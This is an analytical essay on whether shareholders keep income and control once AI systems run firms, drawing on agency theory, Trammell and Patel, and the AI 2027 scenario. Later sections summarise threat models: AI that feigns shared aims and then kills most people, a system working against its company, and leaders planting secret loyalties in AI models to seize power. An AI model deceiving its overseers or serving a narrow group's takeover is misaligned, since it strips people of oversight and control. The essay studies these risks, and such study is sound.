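# Whether human shareholders keep control in scenarios of an AI-run economy

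## What shareholders own and how they control a company

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the operating and management decisions, regardless of who owns its shares. In many scenarios of the future economy, AI systems replace human managers until AI-run firms do most of the producing, buying and selling. These scenarios differ in what happens to the human owners. In some, shareholders give no orders but still collect the profits. In others, a narrow elite (a small group of founders, executives or officials who command the AI systems) holds the real power, regardless of who owns the shares. In the worst scenarios, the owners have neither power nor income.

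Shareholders stopped running large companies long before anyone proposed an AI chief executive, and their investments have still generally made money.

### What a share gives its holder

A share in a company gives its owner a claim on its profit, a vote and the right to sell the share. Suppose an investor owns 10,000 of a ferry company's one million shares, or 1%. In one year the company takes in $20 million in fares and pays $19 million to its crews, fuel suppliers, lenders and the tax office. The remaining $1 million is the residual profit, and her part of it is $10,000. The board of directors decides how much of the profit to pay out, either as dividends or through buybacks, in which the company buys its own shares from holders who want to sell. If the board pays out 40% as dividends, she receives $4,000. Her other $6,000 stays in the business, where it might help buy a new ferry that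 should make her shares worth more. In a year when fares bring in only enough to cover the $19 million in costs, there is no profit to share, but the company still pays its crews and lenders everything it owes them.

A shareholder's cash-flow rights are her claim on dividends, buybacks and whatever remains after the company pays its debts. Control rights are the power to decide what a company does, either directly or by choosing and removing those who decide. A company can distribute these rights in different proportions. Non-voting shares carry income but no vote, and dual-class shares give one class more votes per share than another.

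In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort proposals for spreading the wealth of a highly automated economy by how much control over firms they give citizens. A universal basic income pays citizens cash and leaves them to influence firms through elections and regulation. A state fund that owns shares also gives the state a shareholder's votes. Giving citizens their own shares lets them vote directly, provided the shares carry voting rights. Trammell and Ho caution that these proposals don't fall on a single scale of control, since a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over firms than millions of scattered holdings would.

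Shareholders can generally sell their residual claims without the permission of the other parties to the firm's contracts. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, made this right part of their definition of the corporation. A partner in a small partnership usually needs the other partners' consent to sell.

### How an order reaches the staff

Suppose the ferry company's shareholders want to close a loss-making winter route. They cannot order the captains to stop sailing it. Shareholders have no right to manage the business from day to day, and every US state has a rule to that effect, according to the legal textbook site Open Casebook. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, the *General Corporation Law* places the business under the management or direction of a board.

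So the shareholders go through the board. At the annual meeting they elect directors who favour closing the route. If the sitting directors resist, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove them, with or without cause. The main exception is a board whose members serve staggered terms, where shareholders need a cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The new board resolves to close the route and instructs the chief executive, who sets a date and reassigns the ship. Managers change the rosters, and the crews stop sailing the route. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law. Shareholders can influence nearly everything else only by choosing who sits on the board.

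Information about a company travels up from its employees to its board. In a ferry company, for example, crews know which sailings run empty, managers turn that knowledge into figures, and the chief executive presents the figures to the directors. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. A board may therefore lawfully know the company mainly through what management tells it. Fama and Jensen (1983) observed that when organisations separate management from risk-bearing, they generally also separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. In a company, managers have the first role and the board has the second.

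### Why most shareholders direct very little

The investor with 1% could campaign for better directors. If the campaign cost her $50,000 and raised the company's value by $1 million, she would gain $10,000 on her shares and end up $40,000 worse off, while the other shareholders would gain $990,000. The reference entry *Separation of Ownership and Control* attributes shareholders' weak control over management to this sort of collective action problem among dispersed owners.

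Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, documented the separation of ownership and control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They compiled lists of the largest shareholders in big US companies and found that top managers often owned trivial stakes. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, credit them with the first systematic evidence of this. Berle and Means concluded that the interests of those in control were "different from and often radically opposed to those of ownership". Later historians have disputed how general the pattern was. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, reviewed this later research and agreed that ownership in US public companies had been far from uniform, but they still found the separation an appropriate starting point for analysing how those companies are governed.

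Jensen and Meckling gave the problem its modern form. A principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent, who has aims of their own. The agent usually also knows more about the work, and the difficulty of getting such a person to serve the principal's interests is the principal–agent problem. Its price has three parts:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

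Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct. The residual loss is the money the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best. If the ferry company's owners spend $60,000 on audits, the chief executive spends $10,000 on a guarantee against misconduct, and she still keeps a half-empty flagship running at a loss of $200,000 because she enjoys the prestige, agency costs total $270,000. Jensen and Meckling did not expect anyone to eliminate these costs, because preventing the last of the losses would usually cost more than it saved.

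The right remedy depends on what the manager is tempted to do. A manager who owns the whole company pays the full price of any luxury he buys with its money. One who owns 2% pays two cents of each dollar, and the other shareholders pay the rest. Ma and Shleifer note that a modest stake or bonus can discourage such waste, since a wasted dollar may bring the manager only a few cents' worth of enjoyment. Preventing theft with bonuses is expensive, because a stolen dollar is worth a full dollar to the manager. Berle and Means worried most about self-dealing and looked to the law for a remedy, while Jensen and Meckling studied perquisites and looked to incentive pay, lenders, boards and takeovers.

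Still, Ma and Shleifer observe that the people whose money corporate managers control have usually got it back, often with a good return. That record is good evidence that shareholders can keep receiving income without day-to-day control, but weaker evidence that they can do so without any control, because courts, auditors and takeover bidders protected them for much of that time.

### Voice and exit

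In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman used the terms "voice" and "exit" for the two ways of disciplining a failing organisation. Shareholders use voice when they vote or speak up, and exit when they sell their shares.

Selling shares affects a company indirectly, by lowering the share price. When many holders sell, executives who hold shares become poorer and the company raises less from issuing new ones. A low price also lets a bidder buy a majority cheaply and vote out the board. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the Fortune 500 companies, or 28%, lost their independence during the takeover boom of the 1980s.

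Exit therefore depends on voice more than it seems to. A hostile bidder buys shares for their votes, and if votes no longer changed who or what ran the firm, management would have much less to fear from a falling share price. Hirschman also argued that easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses its most useful critics.

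### What changes when AI systems run the firm

If AI systems did all of a company's work, including the chief executive's, the Delaware Code would still require a human board, because each director must be "a natural person". Its section on officers, the legal term for chief executives and other senior managers, has no such wording. This omission is only weak evidence that an AI system could be an officer, but even if it could not, a human officer could sign whatever the system proposed.

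The pace of the firm would change first. An AI-run ferry company could reprice every sailing each minute and renegotiate its fuel contracts overnight, while its directors met once a month. If the board has time to examine 50 decisions a month, it can examine one in ten when management makes 500, but only one in ten thousand when management makes 500,000. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in general terms. It says that to stay in control, people must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan. They can lose control without any AI system seizing it, because they have too little time to react or because too many small disturbances arrive at once. One of the paper's examples is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The examples illustrate the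 mechanism but do not measure it in boardrooms. Directors can set limits in advance and use their own AI systems to examine what they have no time to read, but they then depend on those systems.

Chin and colleagues also worry that when an organisation adopts AI-generated strategic plans, its stated objectives may drift from what its members value without any single decision looking wrong. They would let AI systems help set operational targets, with human checks, but leave strategic goals to bodies such as the board.

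Replacing employees with AI systems can also remove a check on management. If a ferry company's chief executive wants ships to sail with overdue safety inspections, she needs an engineer to sign a false certificate and a captain to take the ship out, and anyone involved can refuse or tell the board or the regulator. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers never control their subordinates perfectly, so agency costs arise at every level of a firm. This imperfect control is usually a cost, as they treated it, but it also helps boards learn about things a chief executive would rather hide. A firm without human employees loses that source of information unless somebody has built its AI systems to refuse or report. AI systems can do both, but whoever trains and configures them strongly influences when they do, and that may be the management the board is trying to check.

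Some agency costs might fall under an AI chief executive. It may not want a prestigious flagship, and if it has intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what the person it works for wants, the residual loss could become small. The harder question is whether it works for the board, acting for all the shareholders, or for a founder. Share options discipline a human executive who wants to be rich, but they have no obvious effect on a system whose behaviour comes from its training and instructions.

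### Having control and liking the outcome

Shareholders of an AI-run firm might be happy with it and still have no control over it. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out the terms that the political theorist Brian Barry used to draw this distinction. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability. Power is greater the more opposition you can overcome.

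Suppose a company pays a good dividend with probability 0.95 whether its shareholders stay silent or vote to demand it. Their luck, the probability of getting the dividend without voting, is 0.95. Their decisiveness, the amount by which voting raises that probability, is zero. At a second company, the probability is 0.5 if shareholders stay silent and 0.9 if they vote, so their luck is lower but their decisiveness is 0.4. The first company's shareholders are nominal owners. They hold legal title and may receive income, but they cannot change what the firm does. Chin and colleagues similarly define control as requiring people to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them.

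Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, described capitalists as "systematically lucky" because the structure of society tends to deliver what they want without any action on their part. He distinguishes luck from power by what happens when a group is challenged, because a group that is merely lucky cannot respond. Lukes and Haglund object that this presents power as luck. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on their normal business, and that when outcomes match a group's interests year after year, the institutions that produce the match need explaining. The same objection applies to shareholders. A chief executive who fears a revolt may do what shareholders want without their casting a hostile vote, and it would be wrong to call them powerless because they did not act.

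Whether shareholders control a company therefore depends on what would happen if they wanted something that management did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a related point about freedom with the example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone but could whip them whenever he pleased. Shareholders have far less at stake, but in both cases good treatment depends on someone else's choice.

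Control also has levels, as Chin and colleagues stress, and shareholders can lose a lower one and keep a higher one. They long ago gave up operating decisions such as choosing ferry timetables. The open questions are whether they can still replace the management, change the firm's purpose and take money out.

### Four outcomes for owners

Shareholders could keep both income and control, lose both, or keep only one. Two published scenarios illustrate part of this range. In the Production Web, competition among AI-run firms sidelines even their owners, and in one ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee directs the most powerful AI systems. The grid shows the outcomes from the point of view of ordinary shareholders.

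| | Control kept | Control lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Income kept** | Owners stay rich and can still replace the AI management. | Nominal owners collect dividends they cannot influence; in the committee ending of *AI 2027*, ordinary people prosper on terms the committee sets. |
| **Income lost** | Owners can still dismiss the board, but competition forces the firm to reinvest every return. | In the Production Web, AI-run firms carry on producing and their owners no longer benefit. |

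The same future can fall into different cells of the grid for different people. A committee that commands the AI systems has kept control, and for that committee the future falls in the top left cell.

The bottom-left cell is the least stable of the four. A founder with most of the votes may choose to take no dividend for decades and still control the company. But owners who want a dividend and can never safely vote for one have lost some control, because they can't get money out, so they are moving toward the right-hand column.

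Small shareholders have long had income without control (top right), but laws and other people's votes have protected them. Trammell and Ho describe the extreme form, in which the owners of the robots support everyone else because each owner's cooperation with the others happens to depend on it. A shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end the payments, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such an arrangement.

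## The view that human owners stay rich and remain the final owners

A company can automate every job, including the chief executive's, and still owe its shareholders the profits, because they don't work for the company. Those profits may even grow, at least until competitors automate too and prices fall. People who expect owners to stay rich start from this point, then add arguments about where every chain of ownership must end and how fast capital would grow.

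### A company that automates itself

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, imagines the process at a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother drives one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each replacement raises profits, so a company serving its shareholders well would make them all. Next, an algorithm-run venture capital fund becomes the owner, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep opening mines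 and building factories with hardly any connection to what people want.

But the fund's money must originally have come from people, because people existed before companies and must have paid for the first ones. Whatever those companies bought, and whatever their purchases bought in turn, belongs indirectly to people. Alexander concluded that "humans should always be the stockholders of last resort", then added in brackets, "is this right?" He reasoned similarly about customers. A steel company and a maker of mining robots could in principle trade with each other forever without a human customer, but nobody would have a reason to finance this loop, so it would have to form by accident.

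The argument shows that human money started every chain of ownership, but not that a human is still at the end of each one. Suppose two AI-run firms use their spare cash to buy each other's shares from the public until each owns 90% of the other. If both pay out all their profits, the money still reaches people. Of every $100 the first firm pays out, $10 goes to its human shareholders and $90 to the second firm, which pays $9 to its own human shareholders and $81 back to the first firm, and so on until people have received the whole $100. But people now own only 10% of the shares in each firm, so the two managements can outvote them unless the law stops cross-held shares from voting. If the firms then buy the last 10%, no human shareholders remain. Nothing has been stolen, because every seller received cash. Humans stay the final owners only if enough of them decline to sell, or spend the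 cash on shares in something else.

Alexander worried more about whose purposes firms would serve than about who would legally own them. If a hundred layers separate a raw-materials firm from the nearest human, and each layer's aims differ slightly from the next's, the firm may do things no human wants. He saw a hint of this in a proposal to build floating platforms midway between New York and London, where traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the ocean. He wasn't sure which human's needs the platforms would serve.

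Small errors can compound along a chain of companies. As a made-up example, if each layer preserves 99% of what its owner wants and the losses multiply, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left after 100 layers. If each preserves 99.9%, about 90% is left. Real errors might partly cancel out, and an AI system in the sixtieth layer might ask the human owner what she wants. Money shrinks in the same way if every layer keeps a 1% fee, but an owner can find a fee in the accounts and move to a shorter chain. A long chain therefore puts her wishes at greater risk than her dividends, because she will have more trouble noticing that a mine eighty layers away has cleared a forest she would have spared.

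Alexander did not think even the dividends were safe in the long run. A sufficiently capable firm told to maximise shareholder value might do so in ways that killed its shareholders. He also doubted that the world would ever reach this stage, because he expected a laboratory to produce superintelligence before anyone had built a whole economy around it.

### Why owners' share of income would rise

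In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel work out how much the final owners might receive. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this argument was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

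Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because labour and capital have been complements, meaning that each becomes more valuable when the other is plentiful. Capital here means everything productive besides labour, such as tools, machines and buildings. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. When the rich save and buy more machines, each extra machine earns less, and firms pay more for workers to run them. This keeps capital's share of national income from rising indefinitely, and in developed countries that share has moved between about 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour.

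A robot that can do everything a worker can do needs no worker to run it, so the millionth robot may be nearly as useful as the first. Suppose an economy's workers earn $60 billion a year and its machines, worth $400 billion, earn 10%, or $40 billion, so that capital's share of income is 40%. If the machines multiply tenfold and still earn 10% while total wages stay the same, capital's income rises to $400 billion and its share to 87%. After another tenfold increase, the owners of the machines receive more than 98% of all income, even though total wages have not fallen.

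### Which owners would pull ahead

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to settle higher than any country has recorded, even if everybody then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. They suggest an income Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

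People would not save equally. An owner who reinvests most of her returns grows her wealth faster than one who spends them. Once labour is no longer scarce, her saving no longer raises wages or lowers returns enough to close the gap. New entrepreneurs have also tended to displace old fortunes, but that would stop once the entrepreneurs were AI systems that somebody owned.

Returns would differ too. New firms often grow fastest while they are private, when mainly founders, early employees and large investors can buy in. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They connect the rise to intangible assets such as unpublished technology, which outsiders struggle to value and which may lose value if the firm describes it. Suppose two investors each start with $1 million and reinvest everything, one earning 15% a year on public shares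 and the other 20% on private ones. After 16 years they have about $9.4 million and $18.5 million. The investor in public shares has about nine times her original wealth, but her part of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to about a third.

Trammell has since played down this concern. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he said private companies made up well under 20% of the market value of US companies, excluding tiny ones. He guessed it would keep getting easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole market, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long.

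Appetite for risk also affects who ends up richest. Suppose a bet triples the stake with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4. Each dollar staked returns $1.80 on average, but someone who stakes everything ten times has a 99.4% chance of going bust. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, she would stake 40% of her money each time. Trammell and Patel note that if savings rates and investment opportunities are equal, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. They conclude that the world will end up belonging to those who start richest, save the most, take close to the Kelly amount of risk and commit themselves most firmly to continuing.

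Trammell and Patel's conclusion depends on governments doing little to redistribute wealth and the law continuing to protect private property. In *Dos Capital* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed further unstated conditions, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and can still make sensible decisions about it. He wrote that the conclusion is "basic math" if all the conditions hold, but he did not expect them to. The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* raises the possibility of owners losing out through laws too complex for them to follow, without anyone using force.

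### Why money might buy more than it does now

The blogger L Rudolf L argues that capital will matter more after AI replaces labour, partly because money will buy results more reliably. A rich person who wants to build rockets today has to identify exceptional engineers and persuade them to join, and some of those engineers care more about their own projects than about pay. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it. AI engineers would remove much of this difficulty, because anyone who could pay for the computing power could run as many copies of the best one as they liked.

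The same change would close the usual route to wealth for people who start with talent but no money. Alexander's summary of this part of the case, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), is that if everybody has about equally good AI investment advisers, everybody earns about the same return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was when AI took over. Trammell and Patel go further and expect the gaps to widen.

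Alexander gave reasons to doubt that the distribution of wealth would freeze. He thought it quite likely that voters would tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats much more than they tax today's entrepreneurs, whose work they still need. He also pointed out that people who start with nothing could do well if they invest early. If everyone received a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments grew a thousandfold in a year, a deliberately extreme rate, someone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. Under those assumptions, the main divide might be between people who were alive at the start and people born later.

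### The economists' objections

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepted that AI might raise capital's share of income but doubted that the share would approach 100%. He argued that a share near 100% would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people, leaving humans no comparative advantage in anything, or that capital grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the next machine earns enough to justify its cost, however many machines already exist.

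Rapid progress makes it harder for capital to keep accumulating, because it also makes machines obsolete. Suppose an AI server costs $100,000 and loses 30% of its value in a year, mostly because better ones appear. Its owner needs to earn $30,000 a year to cover the loss, plus $3,000 if she wants a 3% return for waiting. A server that earns less than $33,000 isn't worth buying. If adding more servers pushes earnings below that amount, perhaps because land or energy runs short, the stock of capital stops growing. Albrecht suggested that capital's share of income might then settle at 70% or 80%.

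A hurdle of 33% is easier to clear if machines can build machines. In a model that Trammell published later, the growth of capital depends on how many robots one robot can build in a year. Albrecht's hurdle would then require a robot to build a copy of itself in about three years. That doesn't sound impossible for advanced robots, but they would have to keep up the pace as good sites and cheap energy ran out, and nobody yet knows whether they would.

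Trammell's model comes from Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), where he took up a different objection, that people will go on paying for human work because a human does it. He began by showing how powerful this preference could be. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, so the preference for human services looks mild. But human services stay scarce while machine-made goods multiply, and prices follow the value of one more unit. With L fixed at 1, people receive about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Consumers have so many machine-made goods by then that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

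In the interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment that provides some evidence of this preference. Participants spent real money on an art print and valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI system had. When the researchers told them there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made one did not change. The result suggests that people pay for a connection with a particular artist, which is hard to sell in bulk. But Imas said economists lacked the data to tell how much of the economy such a preference could sustain.

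Trammell still thinks that labour's share will probably fall towards zero. He argues that AI systems will invent new products, so consumers won't tire of machine-made goods as quickly as the formula implies. His example is an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and telephones, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. He adds that a labour share that stayed below, say, 5% would affect inequality in much the same way as a share of zero. This weakens the complaint that Trammell and Patel rely on an extreme endpoint, although Albrecht's figures would leave workers with 20% or 30% of income, and that society would be very different.

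None of these objections gives much reason to think that the owners would lose their wealth. If capital receives 75% of income in a far larger economy, shareholders as a group are still extremely rich. Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive global tax on capital, but Albrecht's reply even favours the owners. He argued that if savers insist on 4% after tax, a 50% tax on their returns will stop them from financing any machine that earns less than 8%. There will be fewer machines and lower wages, while the savers still get their 4%. Mowshowitz answered that taking money from the rich and giving it to others clearly reduces inequality, and that in so wealthy an economy a very small tax could support everyone. Trammell and Patel had already accepted that taxing capital would slow growth, and still thought the tax worthwhile. Both sides assume that a government can still collect the tax.

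### What this view leaves owners to decide

In Trammell and Patel's scenario, owners would have few decisions to make. AI systems would choose the investments, and people with the same budget would get equally good advice. Owners could still set how much to spend and how much risk to take, so they would control their portfolios but not the firms in them. Some might lose even those choices. Trammell and Patel expect the families whose wealth lasts to use trusts that prevent heirs from spending it quickly, and they advise anyone who wants their descendants to own a large share of the world to restrict their own choices and those of their heirs. An heir to such a trust would nominally own a vast fortune but have little say over it. If fortunes held in these trusts grow fastest, much of the world's wealth would eventually belong to these heirs.

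Small shareholders could also get richer every year while their influence over companies shrank towards nothing. The investor whose $1 million in public shares became $9.4 million can buy far more than before, but her votes carry less weight because they depend on how much she owns relative to everyone else, and her share has fallen.

Large owners are in a stronger position. In the interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, who could have the company pay out its wealth as dividends but prefers it to build data centres. Meta's other shareholders can sell their shares, but Zuckerberg decides how much of the profit they receive in cash.

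Many people own too little for the view to cover them. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of the public shares owned by households, and the poorest half held 1%. Trammell and Patel say the poorest half have about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. They consider a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy because it helps produce neither robots nor the luxuries that the very rich will want. Trammell and Ho warn that people with little savings when AI takes their jobs would be unable to support themselves.

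Alexander is more relaxed about people in this position. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and joked that the worst an ordinary person has to fear is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. A small fraction of an enormous fortune could make millions of people comfortable, but it would be a gift, and they would have no say in how long it continued.

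Trammell and Patel want governments to spread the ownership of capital itself, because they think cash payments alone would leave "real power" with a few. But they don't explain how a shareholder would get an AI-run firm to do anything. That depends partly on whose instructions the firm's AI systems follow. In his reply to Rudolf, Alexander expected AI companies to tell their systems to obey the company, and governments to prefer systems that obeyed the government. He wondered whether anyone was asking officials to check the developers' written rules for a line about whose orders prevail in a conflict. A shareholder those rules don't mention can still collect a dividend, but she can't change what the firm does without the cooperation of those they do mention.

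## The view that a small group ends up in charge

AI companies write documents that set out how their systems should behave and whose orders they should follow. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), control of one such document decides who holds power. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the world in AI. In one of the two endings, AI systems that only pretended to share human aims kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the slowdown ending, people keep control of the AI, but only about a dozen have much say in what it does.

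### How one company absorbs its rivals

In October 2027, a leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's most advanced system may be working against the company. The US government amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers replace the suspect system with a weaker one whose reasoning they can read.

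The delay shrinks OpenBrain's lead over China, so the President gets the company more computing power. He uses the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the most advanced AI projects at five rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders make this possible by accepting token payments and not suing. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure.

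The rivals' shareholders lose money in this bargain. If a company accepts $1 billion for $100 billion worth of chips, an investor who owns 1% of the company loses $990 million. A chief executive who owns 2% loses almost $2 billion, but he may get a seat beside the President, a benefit the other shareholders don't receive. Berle and Means worried about this kind of self-dealing. Courts might later award the shareholders more money, but by then the committee would have decided who commands the AI.

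### Who can change the AI's instructions

OpenBrain's specification, the Spec, is vaguely worded, but it seems to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. A few people in the project fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back because their allies or the AI might betray them, or the researchers checking the AI might catch them.

The committee then writes down the chain of command. Its members are now five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former rivals, and five to ten officials, including the President. Any change to the Spec needs the full committee's approval. The AI systems must put the committee's formal orders first, then those of individual project leaders, then those of everyone else in the project. All members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can get superhuman help with a plot against the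 rest.

Owning shares does not give anyone a seat on the committee. Some of the executives may own a lot of stock, but they are there because they ran AI companies. A pension fund with 5% of OpenBrain has no say over the Spec, even though an official with no shares does.

Shareholders still get rich. By February 2028 OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, and a fraction of a percent of its stock buys the car factories it wants to convert to robot production. In 2029 the stock market soars, and some billionaires become trillionaires. But no matter how rich they get, they rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

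### A new ruling class?

In an online discussion about whether today's investors will end up owning galaxies, one reader took this ending to mean that the committee had replaced the shareholders as the ruling class, as industrial capitalists once replaced the aristocracy. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, replied that no chief executive could take over alone, because he would need the help of government and business leaders, some of whom might be the company's biggest shareholders. Alexander thought that once enough of the existing elite was involved, they might well keep money for the same reasons the present system does. He cited a passage near the end of the scenario as evidence that wealth survives.

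They may both be right, because the reader was talking mainly about control rights and Alexander about cash-flow rights. But Alexander's argument is stronger for some shareholders than for others. Committee members who own stock want their shares to stay valuable, and they could achieve that without protecting anyone else's. If OpenBrain had a billion shares and issued another billion to the members, an outside investor's 1% would become 0.5%. Shareholders can normally fight such a move in court or vote out the directors who approved it, but here they would be fighting the people who command the AI, including the President.

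### Why instructions can matter more than votes

Suppose the ferry company's shareholders elect a new board, which dismisses the chief executive. If people run the company, the dismissal works because the bank stops honouring her signature and the captains stop taking her orders. If AI systems run it, they have to stop taking her orders too. If their instructions tell them to obey whoever the board appoints, the shareholders' votes still affect how the ships are run. If the instructions name her personally, or a committee that shareholders don't elect, the dismissal is legally valid but the ships keep sailing to her timetable until someone forces a change. A court could probably force that change at a ferry company, but it would have more trouble with a company whose AI also ran the police and the army.

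The view that shareholders stay in control also assumes that the AI tries to do what they want. But executives and engineers write its instructions, and most shareholders have no direct way to influence what they write, especially if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a year.

Alexander expects the instructions to tell the AI to serve its users well, obey national law and defer to some sort of corporate board. He expects the government to join that board once it understands the national security stakes. If shareholders elected most of the board, they would keep a means of control that they lack in the slowdown ending. At a company where a founder holds most of the votes, however, only the founder could use it. Giving the government a seat would weaken shareholders' position, but much less than leaving the elected board out of the instructions.

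### Why rulers have needed helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who wanted to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI workers could remove that need. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* gives the examples of soldiers, who could refuse an order, and officials, who could carry it out slowly, whereas AI agents might do neither. The post assumes that AI systems reliably obey whoever operates them, though it calls this "a tall ask". If they don't, the small group loses control along with everyone else, as happens in the other ending of *AI 2027*.

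Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how a president or chief executive could take control from inside an institution by replacing subordinates with loyal AI systems. Where the law requires a human, the leader would appoint the most loyal person available and tell them to follow the AI's instructions. The leader could also order the AI to make its successors secretly loyal to him, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think would probably be legal. Once robot armies are stronger than human armies, a coup's success depends on whom the robots obey, rather than on what soldiers are willing to fight for. The same research group later published Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a scenario about a single executive.

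Power is currently spread much more widely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. It warns that AI could displace workers, who would then lose most of their economic and political power. Shareholders would also lose the check that workers provide on management.

### Could a chief executive capture the AI?

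Alexander thinks it would be very hard for one person to take control. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey him personally would have to change its published instructions, and the researchers responsible for them, the shareholders and the government would all object. To do it in secret, he would have to replace those researchers with people loyal enough to betray the public but skilled enough not to destroy the world by mistake. They would then have to alter every important model, probably over several months, without a colleague asking questions or alerting the government. The company would also need a lead so large that all its rivals together couldn't stop it.

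A chief executive plotting a coup would also have trouble choosing when to start. If he waits until everyone understands what AI can do, the government will be watching him as closely as it watches foreign rivals. If he starts early, he has to hold the conspiracy together for years. He would also be risking prison when he could become a trillionaire without a coup. Alexander compared the plan to a hospital's chief executive getting the staff to poison the 1% of patients he disliked. Alexander also observed that OpenAI's safety researchers had repeatedly criticised their chief executive, left and founded competitors, so they seemed unlikely to follow him into a coup.

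One critic answered that Stalin rose largely by putting loyal people in key posts, and that a chief executive could find an innocent-sounding reason for each step. Alexander replied that Stalin killed most of the people who spoke out, and that no other authority was strong enough to stop him. Another participant asked whether it would be equally hard for a whole company to use its AI to serve its own interests against the rest of the world.

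The obstacles Alexander describes are mostly people whom a lone plotter would have to deceive. In the slowdown ending, the executives and officials act together, so they only have to deceive the public. The President approves, the rivals' leaders have seats, and the researchers get more staff. The outside shareholders lose their influence without a coup.

Automation also shrinks Alexander's obstacles over time. While people do the research, dozens or even hundreds of them may see enough of a major new model to notice that something is wrong. If 200 people could notice, and each independently had a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance of nobody speaking up would be less than 2%. If automation left only ten, that chance would be about 82%. The real figure could be higher, because whoever is in charge would choose the ten.

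The number of human employees can fall without anyone plotting to take control. AI researchers are cheaper and faster than human ones, and a company that keeps its people for safety's sake may lose to one that doesn't. Shareholders might demand the replacement themselves, which would remove the people most likely to warn them. In *AI 2027*, employees kept OpenBrain's chief executive in his job, whereas an AI workforce would not have protested unless someone had trained it to.

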